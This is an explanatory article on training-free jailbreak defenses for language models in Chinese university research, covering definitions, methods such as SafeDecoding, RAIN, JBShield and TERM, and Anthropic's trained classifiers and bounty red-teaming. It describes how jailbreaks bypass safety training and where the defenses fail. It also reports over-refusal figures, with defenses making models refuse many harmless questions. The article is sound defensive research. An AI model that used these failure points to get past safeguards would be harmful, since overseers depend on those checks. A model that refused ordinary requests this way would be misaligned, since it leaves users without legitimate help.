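# Training-free jailbreak defenses in Chinese university research: how common they are and why

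## What counts as a training-free defense, and what "dominate" could mean

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine how likely each next token is. Its training text includes harmful material, so developers give it safety training before they release it. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, in this case harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, the developer trains a reward model on their picks, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

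A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a safety-trained model give an answer it would normally refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a Shanghai Jiao Tong University survey of jailbreak research with one co-author at Microsoft, defines this formally. The attacker starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and transforms it into a different prompt. The attack succeeds if a judge, given the response and the original request, decides that the response does what the request asked. The judge is given the original request because the transformed prompt may no longer show what the attacker wanted.

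Some jailbreak defenses involve training. In adversarial training, the developer retrains the model on attacks to make it resist them. A developer can also train a guard classifier, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as harmful so that the system can block them. Other defenses, which researchers call training-free, leave the model's weights unchanged and instead alter the prompt, the way the model picks its tokens, or the finished answer. Chinese universities are sometimes pictured as publishing training-free defenses while large Western developers train theirs, which suggests that training-free work dominates Chinese jailbreak research. That claim may be true, but it is hard to check because people disagree about what "training-free" covers and "dominates" can mean at least three things.

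### Attack success and over-refusal

The standard measure of a defense is the attack success rate, the number of jailbreak attempts that worked divided by the number tried. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test of 500 adversarial prompts on Llama-2-7B-chat, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, inspect and retrain). A classifier judged 37.6% of the answers safe, so 312 attacks succeeded, a rate of 62.4%. With a defense called SafeDecoding, 94.6% of the answers were judged safe, so 27 attacks succeeded and the rate fell to 5.4%.

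That looks superb until one reads the next column. Pan and colleagues also asked 753 harmless questions, and the share the model refused went from 5% to 54%, which is to say from about 38 questions to about 410. This is over-refusal, the usual side effect of a defense, and it is why an attack success rate means little by itself: a model that refuses everything scores a perfect zero. Over-refusal isn't a fixed price, though. SCANS, a method that shifts the model's internal activations as it writes, let only 11 of the 500 attacks through, and with it the model refused under 1% of the harmless questions. (These figures come from a single small model, and the refusal counts from a keyword search, so they are too thin to rank methods on.)

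Papers also report a "defense success rate", but they don't all define it the same way. Pan and colleagues use the term for the share of answers that are safe, which is 94.6% in the example. Xu, Hu and colleagues use it for the relative drop in attack success, which on the same numbers is (62.4 − 5.4) / 62.4, or about 91%. The difference can be much larger. On undisguised harmful requests, the undefended Llama model already gave safe answers 99.78% of the time, so a defense that did nothing would score 99.78% by the first definition and zero by the second.

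Researchers also disagree on what counts as a successful attack. Yi and colleagues note that some search the answer for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if they find none, while others ask a strong language model to judge. Success rates from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

### Two ways of sorting defenses

Pan and colleagues, most of them at Wuhan University, describe training-free alignment as intervening in how a model generates text "instead of modifying model parameters" (its weights). They sort the methods by when each one intervenes.

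Prompt-level defenses work on the prompt before decoding, for example by adding safety instructions, giving the model a few sample dialogues to imitate (in-context learning), or screening the prompt for signs of an attack. Decoding-time defenses change token probabilities or internal activations during decoding, or search possible continuations for a safer one. Other defenses filter or correct the finished answer after decoding.

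The access a defender needs depends largely on the stage at which the defense acts. Defenses that act on prompts or finished answers need only black-box access, meaning access to the model's inputs and outputs, so they can protect a closed model such as GPT-4, which outsiders reach only through its developer's interface. Decoding-time defenses generally need white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations, and Pan and colleagues rate every type as inapplicable to closed models.

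Their categories are clear, but the principle behind their examples is hard to find. They class Aligner, which trains a separate model to correct answers, as a post-decoding method, and HarmAug, which trains a small guard model to copy a large one, as a pre-decoding method. Yet they class SafeDecoding as fine-tuning, although it also trains an additional model and leaves the protected model unchanged.

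*Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) has a more consistent definition, under which a method is training-free if it does not fine-tune the language model itself, even if it adds a module that rewrites the answers. But a guard classifier also leaves the protected model unchanged, however much training the classifier itself needed. A good part of what Western developers do would therefore count as training-free, and the contrast with Chinese university research would disappear simply because of how the term is defined.

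Yi and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), divide defenses into prompt-level and model-level. Prompt-level defenses detect suspicious prompts, perturb them, or add protective system prompts (standing instructions a developer places before the user's text). They describe model-level defenses as leaving the prompt unchanged and fine-tuning the model.

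The division between prompt-level and model-level defenses doesn't match the one between training-free and trained defenses. Of the taxonomy's five model-level types, only supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback retrain the protected model. The other three analyze gradients or token probabilities, have the model review its own answer, or have another model do the checking. The prompt-level group, in turn, includes a method that fine-tunes the model to answer safely whenever a secret string appears in its system prompt. Counting "model-level" papers as trained defenses therefore gives the wrong total.

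### Four levels of training

A better question to ask of each defense is what its makers had to fit to data, and what they left fixed.

| What the makers fit | Examples | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A handwritten reminder to answer responsibly | None |
| Something small, with all model weights fixed | A prompt prefix, a detection threshold, a steering direction | None |
| A separate model | A guard classifier, Aligner | The helper's |
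| The protected model | Safety fine-tuning, adversarial training | The protected model's own |

A steering direction is a list of numbers that the defender adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to push its behavior one way. It makes sense to call a defense training-free if it updates no model weights, whether in the protected model or in a helper model. This definition separates the first two rows of the table from the last two.

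Three methods test the line, and they land on different sides of it.

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, use gradients to search for a 15-token prefix that makes the model refuse attacks and still answer ordinary questions. They write that the method "trains a prompt control" and present it as a combination of training-based and test-based defense, the latter applied when the model is in use. Prompt Adversarial Tuning still counts as training-free because it fits only the prefix and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

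*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is not training-free. It leaves the original model unchanged but requires fine-tuning a second, "expert" version on refusals to 36 harmful queries. At the start of each answer, it mixes the expert's token probabilities with those of the original.

Other researchers place SafeDecoding differently. Mo and colleagues list it among test-based defenses. Yi and colleagues don't name it, but they describe what is evidently the same method in a group that they say needs no weight updates. The disagreement arises because SafeDecoding uses a decoding rule that requires fine-tuning beforehand, and some classifications are based only on what happens while the model answers.

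The third case, *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), uses about 30 jailbreak prompts, along with sets of openly harmful and harmless prompts, to compute two directions in the model's activations and two thresholds for detecting an attack. When it detects an attack, it strengthens one direction and weakens the other. This is again a small fit that leaves every weight fixed, and Pan and colleagues treat methods that steer activations in this way as training-free. Zhang and colleagues apply a stricter standard to a rival method that tunes a prompt prefix, which they class as modifying the model through fine-tuning. By that standard, Prompt Adversarial Tuning would be fine-tuning too.

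In their comparison of defenses, Xu, Hu and colleagues mark SafeDecoding, Prompt Adversarial Tuning and JBShield as requiring fine-tuning. Their criterion is that the defender fine-tunes either the target model or "an alternative model for defense". SafeDecoding meets this criterion. Going by their developers' descriptions, the other two meet it only if "fine-tuning" means fitting anything to data.

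The same table lists all three as "intra-process" defenses, a separate category from fine-tuning, and places their overhead at the moment of use. Whether they count as fine-tuning defenses therefore depends on whether a reader goes by the category or by the fine-tuning column. This ambiguity affects how to interpret the survey's conclusion that fine-tuning defenses dominate, which is a claim about the whole field, not about China.

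Defining "training-free" as not updating a model's weights doesn't track how much compute a defense takes very well. The prefix search by Mo and colleagues updates no weights, but at the settings they report it runs for 100 rounds and scores 512 candidates a round on 25 prompts, which comes to more than a million evaluations before counting the harmless examples. SafeDecoding, which fine-tunes a small add-on to a model on a few dozen queries, probably takes less compute.

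### Whose papers count as Chinese

The claim also needs a rule for what counts as Chinese university research. The only defensible rule is to classify a paper by the institutions printed on it, never by its authors' names. A reader going by surnames might well count SafeDecoding as Chinese, but all its authors give US affiliations (the University of Washington, Pennsylvania State University and the Allen Institute for AI). Prompt Adversarial Tuning, from Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, clearly counts as Chinese academic work.

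Three groups should be counted separately. The first is Hong Kong universities, which have their own funding system, so explanations based on conditions in mainland China may not apply to them. The second is Microsoft Research Asia, a company laboratory in Beijing owned by an American firm, whose papers are poor evidence about what universities can afford. The third is mixed teams, which are common enough to matter. JBShield, for example, has authors at Wuhan University, Xi'an Jiaotong University, City University of Hong Kong and the University at Buffalo. Even the Shanghai Jiao Tong survey is strictly a mixed paper because it has a Microsoft co-author. Some cases will be awkward under any rule, such as the Guangzhou university in Yi and colleagues' paper, which is a mainland institution with a Hong Kong parent, so researchers should say how they classified them.

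### Three meanings of "dominate"

With both terms fixed, "training-free defenses dominate Chinese university research" could mean:

- Most defense papers from Chinese universities are training-free.
- Most training-free defense papers come from Chinese universities.
- Chinese universities produce a larger share of training-free defenses than Western universities do.

One of these claims can be true while the others are false. In an invented example, Chinese universities publish 100 defense papers, 40 of them training-free, and Western universities publish 40, 20 of them training-free. Most of the Chinese papers involve training, so the first claim is false. Two thirds of the training-free papers are Chinese, so the second is true, but only because Chinese universities publish more defense papers overall. The third is false because 40% of the Chinese papers are training-free, compared with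 50% of the Western ones.

What needs explaining depends on which reading is true. If Chinese universities simply publish more papers, their lead in training-free work needs no theory about compute or reviewers. If most of their defenses are training-free but the same is true of Western universities, the cause is something common to universities in both places. An explanation particular to China is needed only under the third reading, in which training-free defenses make up a larger share of the defenses from Chinese universities than of those from Western ones.

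It is also the one that the usual comparison doesn't test, because comparing Chinese universities with OpenAI or Anthropic changes both the country and the type of institution. A fair comparison is between universities in different countries, or between companies in different countries.

The choice of definition can affect that comparison. Under the rule about weight updates, the one purely Chinese method among the three test cases is training-free and the one American method is not, which fits the popular picture. But the Chinese method is no longer training-free if a fitted prefix counts as training, as it does in the Shanghai Jiao Tong table, and the American method, SafeDecoding, becomes training-free if it is classed as only a decoding rule, as Mo and colleagues class it. Three papers prove nothing about the field, but they are reason enough to do any tally twice, once counting methods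 with small fits as training-free and once not.

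## How the prompt-level and decoding-time defenses work

A model that gives in to a jailbreak is usually still capable of refusing. SafeDecoding, by Xu, Jiang and colleagues, examined which words Vicuna-7B (an open-weight chat model from 2023) was likely to begin its response with under attack. "Sure" was by far the most likely, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often open a refusal, were still among the top candidates. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that in several models' activations, a jailbreak prompt produces much the same internal signal of harm as an openly harmful prompt, along with another signal that pushes the model to comply.

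Training-free defenses try to make a model more likely to refuse, which it can already do, either by adding text to the prompt or by changing the model's token choices or activations as it generates a response.

Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The results from 2023 and 2024 are mainly on models that are now obsolete, such as Vicuna and Llama 2. These results help show how a mechanism behaves, but they are poor evidence of how well it would protect a current model.

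### Adding text to the prompt

Self-Reminder, which Xie and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, wraps the user's text in an instruction to answer responsibly. The instruction is the same for every request and adds about 40 tokens. In-context defense, from *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), instead gives the model a harmful request followed by a refusal as an example to imitate. One example adds about 50 tokens.

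Both have served as baselines for later methods, so independent groups have tested them, though those groups had some interest in showing that their own methods did better. The table gives attack success rates, averaged over the six attacks that Xu, Jiang and colleagues ran and the nine that Zhang and colleagues ran.

| Model | Test | No defense | Self-Reminder | In-context defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
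| Vicuna-7B | Six attacks | 83% | 57% | 65% |
| Vicuna-7B | Nine attacks | 69% | 63% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | Nine attacks | 77% | 63% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | Six attacks | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Nine attacks | 44% | 21% | 17% |
| Llama-3-8B | Nine attacks | 49% | 15% | 7% |

Both defenses help the Llama models considerably but the other two only a little. This is probably because a reminder can only draw on safety training the model has already had, and Vicuna had little. Zhang and colleagues explain the gap differently for in-context defense, saying the Llama models are better at learning from examples in the prompt.

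The test with nine attacks was also harder because, for five of them, Zhang and colleagues generated new jailbreak prompts against the defended model instead of reusing prompts that had worked on the undefended one. Under those conditions, a gradient-based attack on Vicuna-7B succeeded 100% of the time against Self-Reminder, compared with 86% when the model had no defense.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues found that each of these defenses increased running time by only about 1%. The bigger drawback is that they can make the model's answers worse. On MT-Bench, which scores how well a model follows instructions on a scale of 1 to 10, in-context defense barely changed Vicuna's score but lowered Llama 2's from 6.38 to 3.96.

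Self-Reminder has a similar problem with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to steal a car in a video game. In *Root Defence Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested it on XSTest, a set of such questions. Self-Reminder raised refusals from 4% to 52% on Vicuna-7B and from 12% to 92% on Llama 3. Few companies would deploy a defense that refuses nine in ten of these questions, however well it blocks attacks.

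Goal prioritization makes explicit that safety outranks helpfulness when the two conflict, which Self-Reminder only implies. Xu, Jiang and colleagues describe it as combining adversarial training with demonstrations in the prompt. Only the demonstrations are training-free, and a defender can use them on their own.

In intention analysis, the model first states the aim of the request, then answers with that statement in its context. A jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, so a model that has just written down the aim should be harder to fool. The drawback is delay, because the model must write this analysis for every request, including harmless ones, and models write far more slowly than they read. Reading a fixed forty-token instruction adds almost no time, while writing a forty-token analysis takes as long as writing forty tokens of the answer. Zeng and colleagues also object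 that prompt-based defenses in general depend on the model reading the user's intentions correctly, so a misreading either lets an attack through or blocks an innocent question.

Prompt Adversarial Tuning replaces handwritten wording with an optimized 15-token prefix. The developers search for this prefix in rounds. In each round, they use gradients to estimate which token swaps would help, try a batch of them, and keep the best. The finished prefix adds fewer tokens to each request than Self-Reminder does.

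An optimized prefix doesn't always beat a handwritten one. DRO, a related method, optimizes the numerical representation of a safety prompt, which need not correspond to actual words. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, DRO lowered average attack success across five models from 61% to 49%, while Self-Reminder's handwritten prompt lowered it to 43%. On Llama 2, attacks based on a genetic algorithm succeeded more often with DRO (90%) than without it (60%). Prompt Adversarial Tuning may well do better because it fits its prefix directly against attacks, but DRO shows that a fitted prefix can fail badly on attacks it wasn't fitted to.

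### Reweighting token probabilities

A defender who can see token probabilities can adjust them directly instead of relying on prompts. SafeDecoding, the American method with a fine-tuned "expert" model, is the clearest example.

At each step both models rank the possible next tokens. SafeDecoding goes down the two rankings together until they have at least five tokens in common, and keeps only those. It then gives each remaining token x the value

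P(x) = p(x) + α · (q(x) − p(x))

where p(x) is the original model's probability, q(x) is the expert's, and α sets how strongly the expert counts. With α = 0 the original model decides alone, and with α = 1 the expert does. Xu, Jiang and colleagues use α = 3, which goes well past the expert and exaggerates whatever the two models disagree about.

Here is one step with invented numbers, for the first word of an answer to a jailbreak prompt.

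| Token | Original p | Expert q | P with α = 3 | After normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.70 | 0.15 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Here | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0 |
| I | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.30 | 0.64 |
| Sorry | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| As | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

For "Sure", the sum is 0.70 + 3 × (0.15 − 0.70) = −0.95. A probability can't be negative, so the last column sets negative values to zero before scaling the rest to add up to 1 (apart from rounding). The reweighted model begins with "I" instead of the original model's "Sure", and most likely continues with "cannot help with that."

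On a harmless question, the two models mostly assign similar probabilities, so the formula changes them little. If the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.70 and the expert gives it 0.66, the new value is 0.70 + 3 × (0.66 − 0.70) = 0.58, and "Sure" can still be the most likely next token.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues reweight only the first two tokens and generate the rest with the original model alone. This keeps the slowdown to 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. In their tests, average attack success fell from 83% to 4% on Vicuna and from 10% to under 1% on Llama 2. MT-Bench scores dropped by 1% on Vicuna and 5% on Llama 2.

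Other groups got less favorable results with the defense. Zhang and colleagues confirmed a large effect on Vicuna-7B (69% to 10%) but found almost none on Mistral-7B (77% to 72%) or Llama 3 (49% to 45%). Zeng and colleagues found that it made Vicuna-7B refuse 64% of XSTest's harmless questions, up from 4%.

Stopping the defense after two tokens also leaves the rest of the answer unguarded. Xu, Jiang and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses the model began by refusing and then complied. They call these instances rare, but they make up about one in eight responses. Several Chinese groups have built defenses that address this problem by continuing to check the answer as it grows.

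### Scoring and rewinding drafts

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) has the model evaluate its own drafts and back up when it rates them poorly. The method needs no training data and fits no parameters. The team was at Peking University, Microsoft Research Asia, the University of Sydney and the University of Waterloo.

The method treats an answer as a path through a tree in which each branch is a short run of tokens. It works in a loop:

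1. The model samples several possible continuations of the text so far.
2. The search follows the most promising one to the end of the branch.
3. The model reads the resulting draft and answers a multiple-choice question about whether it is harmful. "Harmless" scores +1 and "harmful" scores −1. The model answers twice with the options swapped, in case it simply prefers option A, and the search averages the two scores.
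4. The score updates every branch along the path, and also neighboring branches with similar meaning.
5. The search rewinds to the start and tries again.

After enough rounds the model commits to the continuation that the search visited most often, and the loop starts over from there.

"Most promising" has a precise meaning. The search picks the branch with the highest v + c · u, where v is the branch's average score so far, c is a constant (Li and colleagues use 2), and

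u = p · √N / (1 + n)

Here p is the model's probability for the branch, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all the alternatives. The term u is large for branches with a high p but few visits, so the search can still try other branches when one scores well early.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a compliant opening has p = 0.8, four visits and an average score of −1, and a refusal has p = 0.1, one visit and a score of +1. The compliant opening gets −1 + 2 × 0.36 = −0.28, and the refusal gets 1 + 2 × 0.11 = 1.22. The search goes to the refusal even though its probability was one-eighth as high.

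All this depends on the model's ability to judge harmfulness, and small models judge it poorly. On a set of sensitive questions, LLaMA 7B was correct 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while LLaMA 30B was correct 81% of the time and Llama 2 70B 98%. RAIN also worked better on larger models. Against a gradient-based attack, it lowered the attack's success rate from 86% to 72% on Vicuna 7B, from 83% to 38% on Vicuna 13B, and from 94% to 19% on Vicuna 33B.

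The larger models kept their ordinary performance. On LLaMA 30B, the share of harmless answers rose from 82% to 97% with no loss of helpfulness. The guided search contributed to this gain. When the same model instead wrote 500 answers and selected the one it rated highest, the share reached only 88%, with 500 times the computation.

RAIN takes about four times as long as normal generation, by far the largest slowdown reported for any method here. The attacker optimized against the model alone, without accounting for RAIN's search. Li and colleagues explicitly claim no robustness to attacks designed with RAIN in mind.

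### Probing the model as it writes

Prompting the model for a judgment is slower than reading the judgment from its activations with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. Zeng and colleagues used a probe in *Root Defense Strategies*, published at the ACL conference in 2025. The team was at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua University, East China Normal University and the video company Kuaishou.

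They ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries through each model, recorded the top-layer activations, and reduced these to a few principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). They then fitted a small linear classifier on those components to score harmful queries high and harmless ones low. Fitting it does not change the protected model's weights.

The classifier separated the two kinds of query well. But when Zeng and colleagues applied it to the answers token by token, tokens that began a refusal of a harmful query unexpectedly scored as more harmful than tokens that began to comply. A defense can use this gap whatever its cause, though one plausible explanation is that a model starting to refuse is also detecting that something is wrong.

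At each step, the defense takes the model's top candidates for the next token, computes the activations that would follow each one, and scores the candidates. The published formula picks the candidate with the highest "harmful score", which fits the odd finding, although the text around it describes choosing the least harmful token. The defense repeats this for the entire answer, so it can change the answer's direction mid-sentence. When asked about the best way of stealing a car, one defended model began "The best way of stealing a car is" and continued "not advisable".

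The main results are on plainly worded harmful requests, not on jailbreaks. On the hardest of the three sets, the share of requests the model complied with fell from 89% to 16% on Vicuna-7B, from 46% to 4% on Vicuna-13B, from 27% to 0 on Llama 2, from 13% to 0 on Qwen2, and from 5% to 0 on Llama 3. (For the other two sets, the published table gives identical figures for Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B under every defense, which looks like a copying error.) These results are good, but a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, and a classifier fitted on undisguised queries might miss it.

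The paper's strongest result is its effect on harmless questions. Vicuna-7B's refusals on XSTest fell from 4% to 0%, while those of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 stayed level. Scores for general answer quality fell slightly, for example from 4.63 to 4.42 out of 5 on Llama 2.

The effect on speed is harder to judge. Computing the activations for every candidate roughly halves generation speed, from about 42 tokens per second to 21 on Vicuna-7B. Zeng and colleagues avoid this slowdown by adding a prediction head that estimates the activations with little computation. The defended model then reaches 73 tokens per second, faster than with no defense. But the head belongs to a family of techniques that can speed up any language model, so the fair comparison would be with an undefended model that has the same head. Their speed table doesn't include one.

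The defense only reorders the model's top candidates, so it has nothing safe to choose if an attack pushes every refusal out of that group.

### Steering activations with JBShield

JBShield avoids that limit by changing the activations themselves. Zhang and colleagues, who presented it at USENIX Security 2025, find the two directions it uses by comparing groups of prompts.

To find the "toxic" direction, the method pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones, subtracts the activations of one from those of the other, and uses singular value decomposition to extract the direction that best accounts for the differences. It finds the "jailbreak" direction the same way, using jailbreak prompts paired with openly harmful ones. The directions can be matched to words in the model's vocabulary, and the matches are often sensible, such as "caution" and "warning" for the toxic direction and "sure" and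 "yes" for the jailbreak direction.

When a new prompt arrives, JBShield measures how far its activations have moved along each direction compared with typical prompts. It flags the prompt as a jailbreak only if both measurements pass their thresholds. If they do, it edits the activations h at two chosen layers:

h + δₜ · vₜ at one layer, and h − δⱼ · vⱼ at the other

Here vₜ is the toxic direction and vⱼ is the jailbreak direction. The sizes of the two pushes, δₜ and δⱼ, come from how far apart the groups of example prompts lie on average. The edit makes the harm easier for the model to detect and weakens its tendency to comply, and the model then writes its own refusal.

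Zhang and colleagues tested nine attacks on Mistral-7B, two sizes of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They report that average attack success fell from 61% to 2%, though the rows of their results table average 2.6%. Mistral remained the most vulnerable model, with an attack success rate of 10%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by less than 2%. The defense adds no tokens and requires only one extra pass over the prompt and a few vector operations.

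Attacks designed to push the two signals in the opposite direction succeeded 4% of the time or less on average. For one of the three attack types, the success rate is 0.4% in the text but works out to 3.6% from the table.

JBShield usually detected attack types that weren't among its examples, but for one type the F1 score, which balances missed attacks against false alarms, fell below 0.2 out of 1.

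Zhang and colleagues also tested JBShield on harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping, which they made by replacing the harmful content in 850 jailbreak prompts with something innocent. JBShield correctly cleared 97% of them on Llama 2, but only 19% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. The paper describes this performance as having "slightly declined". On those two models, the toxic direction seems to respond to the wrapping as much as to the harmful content.

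### A 2026 method without a fixed direction

JBShield derives its directions from examples of known attacks, but new attacks keep appearing. Some papers from 2025 and 2026 instead use warning signs that a model produces during normal operation, such as changes in entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases a defense on one of these signs. The team is at Nanjing University, except for one member at Microsoft.

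TERM watches attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. If the model concentrates on a few tokens, the entropy of those weights is near 0, and if it spreads its attention evenly, the entropy is near 1. Some prompts naturally produce more diffuse attention than others, so TERM first records a baseline Hᵇ while the model reads the end of the prompt. During the answer it computes

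ΔH = Hₜ − Hᵇ − δ

where Hₜ is the entropy over the most recent tokens and δ is a small allowance for harmless variation. TERM rescales this number, converts it to a value ηₜ between 0 and 1, and adds it to a running average:

Cₜ = ρ · Cₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) · ηₜ

A change therefore has little effect unless it lasts long enough to build up. Finally, each layer of the model adds an update to the activations it receives, and TERM multiplies one layer's update by ω = 1 − β · Cₜ, with a floor of −1. With β = 2, chosen only for illustration, Cₜ = 0.1 gives ω = 0.8, which keeps most of the update. Cₜ = 0.75 gives ω = −0.5, which halves the update and reverses it.

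The reversal is essential. When Dang and colleagues allowed TERM to shrink the update but not reverse it, the share of attacks blocked on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97% to 42%, hardly better than the 38% with no defense. The baseline and the running average limit refusals of harmless requests. Without either of them, the defense still blocked over 93% of attacks but refused around 80% of harmless requests.

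Dang and colleagues report a "defense success rate", which is evidently the share of attacks that fail. If so, attack success over seven attacks fell from 62% to 3% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 59% to 2% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 70% to 11% on Gemma 2 9B. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, for example from 5.6% to 1.4% on Llama 3.1. In a test of general instruction following, judges preferred the defended models' answers about half the time, as expected if the defense made no difference. The defended models generated text at 94% of normal speed.

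Those three models date from 2024, and the gains vary much more on newer ones. On Qwen3 8B, TERM lowered attack success only from 33% to 32%. On Qwen3 14B, attack success fell from 27% to 21%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. On Qwen3.5 9B, attack success was only 5% without the defense and 4% with it. TERM nearly eliminates successful attacks on one 8-billion-parameter model and does almost nothing on another, so its effect probably depends on details of the model that nobody has identified yet.

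Dang and colleagues looked for layers where entropy separates harmful prompts from harmless ones by comparing harmful requests with grade-school math problems. The two sets differ in many ways besides harm, so the near-perfect separation may partly reflect those other differences. Dang and colleagues leave attacks tailored to TERM to future work.

### What each method needs from the defender

Access to token probabilities falls between black-box and white-box access. Some defenses need more access during preparation than in use, so it helps to list the requirements for each stage separately.

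| Method | To prepare it | While the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder, in-context defense | A written instruction or example | Text only |
| Goal prioritization (prompting form), intention analysis | A written instruction, with examples if wanted | Text only |
| Prompt Adversarial Tuning | Gradients from a model | Text only |
| SafeDecoding | Weights, to fine-tune the expert | Token probabilities from both models, and control over the next token |
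| RAIN | Nothing | Token probabilities, and the ability to rewind |
| Root Defense Strategies | Activations for 200 queries | Token probabilities, activations, and control over the next token |
| JBShield | Activations for about 90 prompts per attack type | Reading and changing activations |
| TERM | Attention patterns, to choose a layer | Reading attention and changing activations |

Defenses that work on probabilities require control over which token is chosen, as well as access to the probabilities. A developer's interface might report the most likely next tokens without letting outsiders replace the one the model chose, which would prevent them from using SafeDecoding. Prompt Adversarial Tuning needs gradients to search for a prefix, but the finished prefix is ordinary text that anyone could add before a prompt to a closed model. It is an open question whether a prefix fitted to one model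 still works on another.

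## How Western developers train their safeguards

A company that serves its own model has every kind of access that the methods above need. It can read the activations, change the token probabilities and retrain the weights. Large Western developers use that access to retrain the model to resist attacks and to train guard classifiers that block what still gets through. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of two generations of guard classifiers. The second generation relies partly on reading the model's activations, as several of the university methods do.

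### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built the first generation of *Constitutional Classifiers* to defend against universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a subject area, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reason that a novice trying to make such a weapon would need reliable answers to a long series of questions, so an attack that works once or twice gives little help. The classifiers don't cover most of the harms in academic jailbreak benchmarks, such as harassment, leaving those to the model's own safety training.

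Training starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is restricted and what is permitted. In the chemical weapons example, acquiring restricted chemicals is off limits and explaining high-school chemistry is permitted. The permitted topics are included to limit over-refusal, since a classifier trained only on forbidden examples might well learn to flag chemistry in general.

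Language models then write most of the training data. A model trained to be helpful but not harmless writes questions for each category, with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and has a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. It also adds ordinary harmless text. If a new threat appears, the team can edit the rules and generate fresh data.

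Anthropic fine-tunes two language models on this material to act as classifiers. The input classifier checks the prompt. The output classifier scores the answer token by token as it is generated, and the system cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold.

Training the output classifier involves a small puzzle. Each label applies to a whole answer, but the classifier has to give a score before the answer is finished. One option is to use the score at the current token, sₜ. Another is to use the highest score so far, which better matches how the system works, because an answer that has been cut off stays cut off. But the second option sends the training signal through a single token, which makes training unstable. Sharma and colleagues blend the two:

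pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the prediction at the third token is 0.2 early in training and 0.9 by the end.

Sharma and colleagues also tested guards that needed no fine-tuning, by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether content was harmful. They tried bare instructions, step-by-step reasoning, and 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more attacks than any of these prompted guards, refused fewer ordinary requests and added less compute. They added less compute partly because they ran on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but one purpose of fine-tuning is to make a small model good enough for the job.

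### Paying people to break it

Anthropic red-teamed a prototype, which means it had people attack the system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and gave them ten questions about weapons. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten, and paid $95,000 in total. An answer counted if it had at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give.

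The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. One report initially looked like a universal jailbreak because of a bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

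Testers' high scores often came from gaming the grader, which makes the defense look weaker than it was. Some testers wrote harmless-sounding paraphrases, and others drew out very long answers that gained points through length. The payment rule could have the opposite effect, because testers earned the payment once they reached half the detail and then had no reason to look for a better attack.

The red-teaming also shows how much each layer contributes. On a random tenth of the testers' prompts, a model with no harmlessness training gave a harmful answer 16% of the time. This figure is low because many testers had changed the meaning of the question to get past the guards. Harmlessness training lowered the rate only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

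The prototype's results are less impressive because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. A later version, retrained on a chemical-weapons constitution with many more permitted categories, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut attack success from 86% to under 5%. The abstract gives both the thousands of hours of human red-teaming and the small increase in refusals, but they describe different systems, because no human red-teamers attacked the later version for the paper.

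### The 2026 successor

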